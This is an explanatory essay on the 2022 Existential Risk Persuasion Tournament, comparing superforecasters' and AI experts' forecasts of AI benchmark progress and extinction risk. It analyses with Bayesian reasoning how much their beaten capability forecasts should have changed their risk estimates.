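# Whether AI risk skeptics updated when their 2022 capability forecasts were beaten

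## The 2022 tournament and the low estimates of AI risk

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how to improve them, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The organisers asked 169 people how likely artificial intelligence, nuclear war, disease and other dangers were to kill a large part of humanity by 2100. They also asked for short-term predictions that could soon be checked, including how well AI systems would score on standard tests. Many participants, especially those with the best forecasting records, thought an AI disaster very unlikely. AI then improved much faster than they had predicted. How much should that have changed their view of the risk, and how much did it?

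The missed predictions were a good reason to expect faster AI progress but, on their own, a much weaker reason to expect disaster, because expecting slow progress was only one of several reasons for the low risk estimates. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports that participants' accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk, even though the most skeptical group had underestimated AI progress the most. Skeptics had also indicated beforehand that such news would not change their estimates much. The Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 with 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk, whose estimates began about 25 percentage points apart. Ezra Karger, the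 Institute's research director, explained in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the two groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and expected the most informative one to close about one point of that gap.

### Who took part and what they did

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. A forum post by the Institute and Rose Hadshar reverses these numbers, but its table of AI estimates includes 88 superforecasters, so there cannot have been only 80.

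A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that won a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Each year the project picked out the top 2% of its thousands of volunteers as superforecasters, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. They had shown they could predict foreign elections, protests or the price of gold a year or two ahead, but nobody had tested them on forecasts reaching to the end of the century.

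The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change in universities, companies and think tanks. About 500 people applied, and analysts used publication records and work histories to decide who counted as an expert in each field. Only about 30 of those chosen answered the AI risk questions as AI experts, so the "expert" figures on AI come from a small group.

The tournament had four stages, which Karger set out for Rodriguez and Harris:

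1. Each person made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters and experts joined teams of experts, and they discussed and revised their numbers.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that the two kinds of participant argued with each other and revised again.
4. Each team looked at what other teams had predicted and made final changes.

Every participant answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe and also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. Participants had to write down their reasons at every stage and produced more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had helped most, and the winners received cash. Forecasting closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

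### Paying for answers that nobody can check

The organisers could pay forecasters for accuracy on short-run questions. They set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. The standard example, the Brier score, penalises a forecaster by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes an event has probability *q* but reports *p* expects a penalty of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

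Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already argued that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. A bonus payable in 2100 would not motivate forecasters, so the XPT used reciprocal scoring. Participants first gave their own estimate, which was unpaid. They then predicted the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates, and the organisers paid them according to how close they came. The idea is that someone trying to guess the considered view of a well-informed group has to think hard about the question itself. The method works only with a suitable group, because a person paid to guess what a random passer-by thinks about a difficult topic might do best to answer 50%.

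Some evidence supports the method. Karger described an experiment in which three groups of 500 members of the public forecast short-run events. One group was unpaid, one was paid for accuracy, and one was paid for predicting superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unpaid group. But nobody knows whether the result holds for forecasts over eighty years.

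That doubt matters because the participants who were best at predicting others' views also gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reported. The post by Hadshar and the Institute offers an explanation that doesn't depend on the low numbers being right. Superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, but they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social circle who have discussed forecasts with one another a lot, and they may just know how their friends think.

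### The estimates

The organisers defined an AI catastrophe as an AI-caused event in which more than 10% of people alive die within five years, which is over 800 million deaths at today's population. They defined AI extinction as AI reducing the human population below 5,000. A future in which AI takes control from people but leaves most of them alive counts as neither, so a forecaster who gave both outcomes a low probability was not necessarily confident that AI would go well.

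The medians, meaning the middle answer in each group, were these:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' figures are nearly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. But the superforecasters' figures are not negligible. They thought AI was more likely to cause extinction than nuclear war, which they put at 0.07%, though they considered nuclear war the more likely cause of a catastrophe, at 4%. "Risk skeptic" therefore means someone who gives AI catastrophe or extinction this century a low but nonzero probability, and who may still think AI is useful.

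Both groups put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroid impacts, at about 0.004%, which counts against the idea that the experts were just more alarmed about everything or worse at handling small probabilities. The geological record supplies a base rate for such causes, a known frequency of past events to start from. AI has no such base rate, and the groups' estimates of its risk diverged.

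In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy weighed the benefits of faster science against its possible dangers. He treated the XPT forecasts as the best available estimates of the risk of future biological catastrophe, but warned that they might be wrong. His results depended heavily on whether he used the superforecasters' numbers or the experts'.

### Four months of argument

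The organisers had hoped that discussion would narrow the gap, but it mostly did not. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the version of the results published in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, concluded that neither side materially moved the other, despite the prizes for good arguments. An ideal reasoner who meets a well-informed person with a very different estimate should usually shift towards it. They suggest that the participants behaved more like people looking for support for what they already thought, and that this is easier the longer it will be before a forecast can be proved wrong. In line with this, those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

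AI was the one partial exception. Between the first stage and the last, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger put little weight on the change, partly because so many participants had dropped out. Commenters on the Institute's announcement cite dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. The superforecasters' median also fell, so the arguments did not make the skeptics more worried.

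### How far to trust the numbers

Karger called the experts a convenience sample, meaning people who were available and willing rather than a cross-section of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and gives AI risk unusual attention, compared with 9% of superforecasters. This probably raised the expert medians. But Karger thought the most worried experts might have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they were staying away because they thought the experts were wrong, so the superforecasters who took part may have been more worried than their peers.

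Effort was uneven too. Karger read the discussions as they happened and found some excellent, while others reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. Participants commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement described hasty notes, replies that took more than a week, and teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and gradually lost the will to continue. The failure to change people's minds under these conditions is weaker evidence that their opinions were fixed than it would be after good discussions. However, the 2023 follow-up, in which people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on AI alone, also ended with little agreement.

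Earlier published estimates may have anchored participants, pulling their own estimates towards the published numbers. Some experts openly based their answers on *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at one in ten. Superforecasters objected that Ord's estimate was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. A commenter on the post by Hadshar and the Institute counted seven earlier estimates in the participants' background material, four of them exactly 5%.

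The organisers saw how strong such effects can be when they surveyed the general public. People first gave a median estimate of 2% for human extinction from AI by 2100. After seeing a list of rare events with known probabilities, such as death by lightning, they gave a median of one in 30 million. When the organisers removed the rarest events from the list in a later version, several people picked the lowest number still on it. Nobody has repeated this test on the XPT's superforecasters or experts, who are more used to working with probabilities, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

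A good record on short-run questions also doesn't settle who is right about 2100. The 2025 essay *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, citing a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, points out that there is no good data on whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting. The exact level of any XPT estimate therefore deserves little trust. A large change in the same people's answers to the same question would tell us more.

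### What the low estimates might have depended on

One possible reason for a low estimate of AI risk is the slow-progress premise, the belief that AI will advance too slowly to threaten humanity within the period asked about. The superforecasters' answers show some sign of this belief. Their median for AI extinction was 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100, so they placed roughly nine-tenths of the century's risk after 2050. They also expected an "advanced" AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, in 2060, while the experts expected it in 2046.

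A premise is load-bearing if its failure would raise the holder's risk estimate substantially. Suppose that extinction requires very powerful AI, and that two people each put the risk at 0.4%:

- Ana gives such AI a 4% chance of arriving this century, and extinction a 10% chance if it does: 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.4%.
- Ben gives it an 80% chance of arriving, and extinction a 0.5% chance if it does: 0.80 × 0.005 = 0.4%.

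Now suppose both become certain that the technology is coming. Ana's estimate jumps to 10%, while Ben's goes to 0.5%. Ana's original estimate depended heavily on her expecting slow progress and Ben's hardly did, though their original estimates would have looked identical in a table of results.

The XPT superforecasters seem to have had some of both. When a closing survey told them to assume human-level AI by 2070, they raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction more than fourfold, but only to 1%, still below the AI experts' estimate without that assumption. In the discussions, the less worried participants argued that progress would slow, but also that researchers would learn to make AI systems act on human values and that people would decline to use systems that looked dangerous. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the organisers compared the third of participants most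 worried about AI with the third least worried, the two groups' median predictions for the next few years hardly differed.

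## How the 2022 forecasts of AI capabilities turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's short-run questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of the questions were about how well AI would do on hard tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading. AI did better on all four than the typical participant expected, and the superforecasters had given the actual results much lower probabilities than the AI experts had. But across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

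### The four AI questions

MATH is a set of problems from mathematics contests for strong high-school students. An AI system has to produce each answer rather than choose from a list. Computer science students who tried the problems scored between 40% and 90%, according to a 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI. When researchers published the test in January 2021, the best model solved about 7% of the problems. The test's creators thought that larger models alone would not bring much progress and that the field would need better algorithms.

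MMLU covers dozens of subjects, from high-school courses to professional exams. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores about 25%. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, scored 44%. Someone at the 95th percentile of human test takers in every subject would score about 90%.

QuALITY tests reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The questions are designed so that a person who only skims the passage will often get them wrong.

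The fourth question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the best-known mathematics contest for high-school students. Contestants try to solve six problems over two days, mostly by writing proofs, and can earn seven points for each.

The Forecasting Research Institute worked out how much probability each group had given to what AI achieved:

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
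|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The AI experts' median forecast for the best MATH score in 2024 was 80%. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, put the actual figure at 94.8% when it settled Barnett's question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021). On MMLU, OpenAI's GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by June 2023, within a few points of the human expert level and more than a year before the end of 2024.

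The Olympiad result surprised both groups most. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard, although none of them solved problem 6, which is usually the hardest. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reported that several AI systems earned a perfect 42 out of 42 at the 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai.

### How to read the probabilities

For questions with numerical answers, participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. A forecaster whose 75th percentile for MATH is 85% thinks there is a 75% chance that the best score will be 85% or lower.

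An analyst has to interpolate to get the probability of a result between two of these numbers. Suppose the same forecaster's 95th percentile is 95%, which leaves a 5% chance of anything higher. A score of 90% is halfway between 85% and 95%, so if the chance of a higher score falls steadily over that range, the forecaster gave a score above 90% about a 15% chance.

The Institute's percentages are probably the chances that forecasters gave to a result at least as good as the real one. If a forecaster is well calibrated, results given a 25% chance should happen about a quarter of the time, so the AI experts' forecasts for MATH and MMLU appear to have been too low but not absurd. A result given a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 questions.

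These percentages are less exact than their decimal places suggest. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the AI experts' 95th percentile for MATH was 95%, so a score of 94.8% should have had a chance of about 5%, but the Institute's figure is 21.4%. The Institute may have accepted a lower score as the official result, since people disagree about which results count. For example, commenters on Steinhardt's post argued about whether a model could use a calculator.

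Another possibility is that the Institute averaged individual forecasts. If three experts give a result chances of 1%, 5% and 57%, their average is 21% but their median is 5%. Either way, on every question the experts gave the result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did.

### A warning the year before

The XPT's participants had recent evidence that forecasters underestimate AI. In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a contest on Hypermind, a platform where people earn money for accurate predictions. Forecasters predicted the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks, or standard tests, by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool.

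Forecasters predicted scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU for June 2022. The results were 50.3% and 67.5%, both far in the tails of the forecasts. They had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would score even 20% on MATH.

Part of the miss on MATH was bad luck. Google published the record result, from its Minerva model, on the day the forecasts came due. If it had published a day later, the first year's forecast would have looked far better. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range forecasters could give.

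But forecasters without that limit did badly too. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a special interest in AI. Samotsvety's 75th percentile forecast for 2026, four years later, was a score near 50%. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the Hypermind forecasters, so specialist knowledge did not prevent bad forecasts at that point.

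AI progressed somewhat faster than predicted on a test of understanding video, but somewhat slower on a test of recognising images altered to fool the system.

Minerva's result came out around the time the first XPT forecasts were due, and many superforecasters seem to have missed it. Their initial 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above a score that AI had already reached. They raised their forecasts substantially by October. One XPT forecaster cited Steinhardt's contest and wrote, "So I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress!" The superforecasters' final forecasts were still too low.

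Better forecasts were possible at the time. In July 2022, Steinhardt published predictions of the best scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks in June 2023, and the Metaculus community made its own. Both forecasts predate the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The best scores were 69.6% on MATH, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th. The Metaculus forecast did slightly better overall.

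Steinhardt ranked the XPT's AI experts next and the superforecasters below them. The experts' median for 2024 was almost identical to his own, but he judged their range too narrow. His ranking was provisional, because he was writing in 2023 and the XPT had asked about 2024, but the eventual scores supported it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, concludes from this contest that machine learning researchers had improved by the second year while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. The evidence for improvement is thin because, apart from Steinhardt, the researchers whose forecasts he evaluated in the second year had not made formal forecasts in the first. In the first year, he relied mostly on conversations with colleagues. He suspected that experts thought harder when they wrote down a number and had a small reward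 for accuracy. Experts willing to do that may also forecast better than the rest of their field.

### The cost of training

XPT participants also forecast how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Companies had been improving their models partly by spending more on computing power for training, the process in which a model learns from a large body of data.

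The median forecasts for 2024 were $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. The expert figure includes specialists in other risks because too few AI experts answered the question to analyse separately.

The superforecasters' figure was too low almost as soon as they gave it. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* cites the research group Epoch's estimate that OpenAI spent $50 million training GPT-4 in 2022. OpenAI had not yet announced the model, so the participants could not have looked up the cost.

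By October 2024, Metaculus had resolved the first yearly question in *What will the most expensive AI training run be* at $178 million. That is about five times the superforecasters' median for 2024 and more than their 2030 median of $100 million.

The participants gave written reasons for expecting so little growth. Some teams noted that the cost of the largest runs had stayed around $10 million for several years, and that technology companies such as Meta and Google were cutting spending. Others thought that cheaper computing and better algorithms would offset the cost of larger models. One team argued that developers were running short of text to train on, and that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla, a language model DeepMind had introduced earlier in 2022.

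Some mistakes were more basic. Hadshar found in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that some participants had used outdated figures for the price of computing power. Without realising it, they predicted that the lowest future price would be higher than the price at the time.

Discussion made the experts' cost forecasts worse. According to a commenter on the 2023 Planned Obsolescence post who had looked through the full XPT results, the experts started well above the superforecasters and then lowered their numbers, while the superforecasters raised theirs only slightly.

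An error about spending matters because it affects estimates of when more powerful AI will arrive. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra built a model that estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computing power for transformative AI. In the XPT, this meant AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. Cotra's own median date was 2050. When Hadshar replaced Cotra's inputs for spending, computing prices and efficiency with the superforecasters' median forecasts, the date moved to about 2090. The largest cause was spending, which their forecasts implied would double only every 8.4 years.

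But the superforecasters expected slower progress than even these inputs implied. Cotra's model with their numbers gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, whereas their median was 3.75% when the organisers asked them directly. Correcting the cost forecast would therefore remove one reason for expecting slow progress but not others, such as doubts about whether computing power matters most or whether any technology could make the economy grow that fast.

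### Accuracy across all 38 questions

The other resolved questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and some other measures of AI progress. When all the questions are averaged, the superforecasters' poor showing on AI no longer stands out. The most and least accurate groups in the XPT differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the gap between a median performer and one slightly above average, and the difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have placed them around the 3rd percentile of XPT participants.

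The experts made large mistakes of their own on green technology. Both groups expected it to advance faster than it did, and the experts in that field were further off:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes per year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

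Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and green technology. The experts' forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. The AI results therefore do not show that experts generally forecast their own subject better than skilled generalists do, or that superforecasters underestimate every new technology.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The Forecasting Research Institute found weak evidence that these median forecasts beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

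The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have done very badly on MATH, where the best score rose from about 50% to about 95% in two and a half years. Someone who usually expects little to change can therefore score well overall and still miss the one area where change is fast.

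Another set of forecasts complicates the idea that people generally underestimate AI. In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, with questions covering periods from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers.

The analysis tested for bias by checking where each result fell within the forecast range. If the forecasts were unbiased overall, about as many results should fall in the top tenth of the range as in any other tenth. Results across all the questions were spread evenly in this way, but they were higher than forecast on benchmarks and lower on computing power and the number of research papers. Forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high, though chance could explain so small a difference.

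One interpretation is that AI was improving quickly on tests while its effects outside the laboratory lagged behind. But the measures other than tests were poor guides to AI progress. One tracked the world's fastest supercomputers, which scientists mostly used for physical simulations. Another counted new papers over six months, a number that depends on when conferences set their deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT's release, or too soon after it for ChatGPT to have affected the economy. The pattern also did not hold for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasts for that year were about right on most benchmarks, while AI companies' revenue was nearly twice the forecast.

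### How much four results can show

All four forecasts missed in the same direction. Treating the results as independent and multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance that all four would turn out so well for AI. The AI experts' probabilities give about a 1 in 500 chance.

But the results were closely connected, because improvements in language models raised scores on mathematics, general knowledge and reading together. A forecaster who didn't foresee those improvements would be wrong on several questions at once. If the connection were perfect, the chance of all four results would equal the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The true chances lie somewhere between these numbers and the much smaller ones, but nobody knows exactly where.

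Even the generous calculation, together with the cost forecast, is good evidence that the superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would advance, and fairly good evidence that the XPT's AI experts had a better picture of the next few years. It is weaker evidence about what AI can do outside tests, because all four questions involve problems with clear standards for a right answer. Planned Obsolescence points out that tasks that are easy to specify are also disproportionately easy for AI. Its author knew of no AI system that had organised a wedding from start to finish by August 2026, a month after the perfect Olympiad scores.

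The near-zero correlation between accuracy and risk estimates is also based on these 38 questions. The Institute divided the participants into four groups by accuracy, and the groups' median risk estimates did not consistently rise or fall with accuracy. None of the correlations was statistically significant.

This makes it hard to use the XPT to show that one side of the AI debate has better judgement, but it is not strong evidence that accuracy and risk estimates are unrelated. Each person answered only some of the short-run questions, which makes individual scores noisy, and a participant who was badly wrong about AI could make up for it with accurate forecasts about hydrogen or nuclear weapons. Comparing estimates of AI risk with accuracy on the four AI questions alone would be more relevant, but those questions are so closely connected that they would be closer to one test than four.

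The next large group of XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

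## How much a missed capability forecast should change a risk estimate

The argument that a missed AI forecast should raise estimates of extinction risk has two steps. First, AI did better on tests than forecasters expected, so it is probably advancing faster than they expected. Second, if it is advancing faster, a disaster this century is more likely.

The benchmark results are good evidence for the first step. The second depends on how dangerous a forecaster already thinks advanced AI would be.

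### From test scores to the pace of progress

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Here the hypotheses are the AI experts' view of AI progress in 2022 and the superforecasters' view. The probabilities that the Forecasting Research Institute published for the four AI questions give these ratios in the experts' favour:

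- MATH: 21.4 ÷ 9.3 = 2.3
- MMLU: 25 ÷ 7.2 = 3.5
- QuALITY: 43.5 ÷ 20.1 = 2.2
- Olympiad gold by 2025: 8.6 ÷ 2.3 = 3.7

Under Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing a result equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the four results were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65. Someone who started with even odds between the two views would end up at about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, a probability of about 98.5%.

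That overstates the evidence, because the results were not independent. If they counted as one result, the ratio would be perhaps 3.7, which would raise a probability of 50% to 79%.

The difference matters most to someone who began with a lot of faith in superforecasters. Suppose this person thought the superforecasters' view was ten times as likely to be right as the experts'. After updating by a ratio of 65, they would give the experts' view a probability of 87%. After updating by a ratio of 3.7, they would still favor the superforecasters' view, with a probability of 73%.

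Both ratios show only that the experts were less wrong, not that they were right. The experts gave Olympiad gold by 2025 an 8.6% chance, so a forecaster who gave it 50% would have a ratio of almost 6 to 1 over them.

The results are also weaker evidence about the distant future than about the next few years. In a closing survey, the median probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 was 13% among superforecasters and 20% among AI experts. Someone who trusted the two groups equally might forecast 16.5%. A likelihood ratio of 3.7 in favor of the experts raises the weighted average to 18.5%, and a ratio of 65 raises it only to 19.9%. Deferring completely to the experts, who did better on the benchmarks, would therefore raise the 2070 forecast by only 3.5 percentage points.

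*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends regular tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, partly to find out whose longer-range forecasts deserve more weight. The tournaments would help, but reweighting the forecasts cannot produce a high estimate if every group's forecast is low. Justifying a 40% or 60% chance of AGI by 2070 requires some other argument, such as the fact that the experts also underestimated the pace of progress.

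When asked directly, the superforecasters put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at 3.75%, but their own forecasts of spending and technical progress implied 35% in Cotra's model. Hadshar got 53% from Epoch's Direct Approach, a model that estimates when AI will match human performance on a task important enough to transform the economy. Either these models leave out serious obstacles or the superforecasters' direct answer was much too low.

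The benchmark results also weaken some reasons for expecting slow progress more than others. Hadshar quotes XPT teams who argued that AI enthusiasts had long been too optimistic. That argument looks weaker now that four results have beaten the forecasts. Another team accepted that AI was advancing rapidly in particular domains, but pointed out that this "is not the same as AGI". High scores on mathematics problems weaken that objection much less.

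### From pace to danger

The ratio of 65 compares two views about how fast AI would improve, not a view on which AI kills everyone with one on which it doesn't. Applying it directly to the risk of extinction would therefore be a mistake, and would raise the superforecasters' estimate from 0.38% to about 20%.

The benchmark results would be direct evidence about danger only if people who expected disaster had predicted the scores better than people who did not. But the most and least worried participants made similar near-term predictions. When two groups make the same prediction, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result favours neither.

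A very surprising result can justify a big change in someone's risk estimate, but the size of the surprise alone does not determine how much the estimate should change. Suppose a forecaster gave extinction from AI a 0.38% chance and Olympiad gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance. The gold medal should have raised the extinction estimate to 16.5% (0.38 ÷ 2.3) if the forecaster had thought extinction possible only in a world where AI won gold that early, but left it at 0.38% if the forecaster had thought the medal irrelevant to extinction. Both responses are consistent with the original forecasts.

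What does settle it is how the forecaster connects the pace of progress with extinction. Let X be extinction caused by AI by 2100, and let A be the arrival of AGI by 2070. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of extinction if AGI arrives by 2070, and P(X|not A) is the probability if it does not. The formula averages the two, weighting each by the probability of its condition. Faster progress raises P(A), which moves weight from the second estimate to the first.

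### The closing survey

The organisers ran their closing survey from November 2022 to February 2023. They defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world about as much. They also asked about transformative AI, using 15% economic growth in a year as the threshold.

Hadshar compares the answers with the tournament forecasts of the same people, 78 superforecasters and about 20 AI experts. These are the medians, including the probabilities of AGI and transformative AI that Hadshar gives in a companion post:

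| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 3.75% | 15% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The estimates of extinction from AI are lower than the full tournament's 0.38% and 3% because not everyone answered the survey. The superforecasters' estimate rises by a factor of 4.4 when they assume AGI, measured from the survey respondents' baseline of 0.225%. Using the full tournament's 0.38% as the baseline would mistakenly give a factor of 2.6.

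The survey had no question about the risk if AGI does not arrive by 2070, but the formula gives an approximate answer. The case where AGI arrives contributes 0.13 × 1% = 0.13% to the superforecasters' total of 0.225%. The remaining 0.095% comes from the 87% chance that it does not, which implies a risk in that case of 0.095% ÷ 0.87, or about 0.11%. The same calculation for the AI experts gives 1%.

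This remaining risk could still come from AGI, which could arrive in 2075 and cause extinction before 2100. The superforecasters put the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI at only about 20% by 2050, but about 75% by 2100. Many of them apparently expected something Bostrom would call AGI to arrive this century, but after 2050.

If both conditional estimates stay fixed, a higher chance of AGI by 2070 has these effects:

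| Chance of AGI by 2070 | Superforecasters' extinction risk | AI experts' extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answer (13% and 20%) | 0.225% | 2% |
| 40% | 0.47% | 3% |
| 60% | 0.64% | 4% |
| 80% | 0.82% | 5% |
| 100% | 1% | 6% |

The values between the survey answers and certainty are illustrations, but superforecasters now seem to expect fast progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters' median date for AI reliably completing software tasks that take a human expert eight hours was 2028. The experts' date was two years later.

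For superforecasters, each 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of AGI adds about 0.09 points to the risk of extinction. Raising the chance of AGI from 13% to 60% nearly triples their extinction estimate. The premise of slow progress therefore substantially affects that estimate, and a superforecaster who abandoned the premise without changing the estimate would owe some explanation. But abandoning it completely would only raise the estimate to 1%, still below the AI experts' 3%.

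An estimate of 1% is small next to the experts' numbers, but it is more than four times the original estimate, and some skeptics would have found a rise to that level alarming. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of them wrote in the 2023 follow-up, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

### Why faster progress would not close the gap

The same numbers show that little of the disagreement about extinction risk came from disagreement about AGI by 2070. If the superforecasters had adopted the experts' 20% probability of AGI by 2070 and kept their other estimates, their risk estimate would have risen from 0.225% to 0.29%, closing less than 4% of the gap between the groups.

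Suppose they had kept their own 13% chance of AGI by 2070 but adopted the experts' risk estimates of 6% if AGI arrived by then and 1% if it didn't. Their overall risk estimate would have risen to 1.65%, closing about 80% of the gap. The groups disagreed mostly about what would happen after AGI arrived, or about dangers that didn't depend on AGI arriving by 2070.

News of fast progress could even push the two groups' risk estimates further apart. Based on their survey answers, the estimates differed by about 1.8 percentage points. If everyone became certain of AGI by 2070, the gap would grow to 5 points, because the same news raises risk estimates more among people who think AGI is dangerous. The ratio between the estimates would shrink, but only from about 9:1 to 6:1.

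If superforecasters took the benchmark results into account, their own risk estimate should have risen by roughly the amount that their earlier conditional answers implied. Checking for that rise is a better test than looking for a persistent gap after 2022, which would not show that they had ignored the results.

### How much the calculation can bear

The survey is a rougher source than the tournament. The organisers did not reward good answers, participants did not discuss their answers with one another, and OpenAI released ChatGPT while the survey was under way.

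Some of the answers are also inconsistent. The AI experts' median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 15%, but when the survey asked about the same level of economic growth by 2100, without the label "transformative AI", their median was 5%, even though an event cannot be less likely to happen by a later date. The superforecasters' answers had a smaller inconsistency of the same kind, with 3.75% by 2070 and 3% by 2100. The wording of the question evidently influenced some respondents strongly, so the calculation above is only a rough estimate.

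The survey's wording may also have affected the most important number. Participants were told to assume AGI by 2070 and then asked for the probability of "human extinction", with no mention of AI as the cause. The superforecasters' tournament median for extinction by 2100 from all causes was also 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If they took the survey question literally, the AGI assumption may not have changed their total, and the part they attributed to AI would be smaller than 1%. If they assumed the question was about AI, as its context suggested, the calculation needs no change. Under either reading, their estimate of the danger from AGI is no higher than the table shows.

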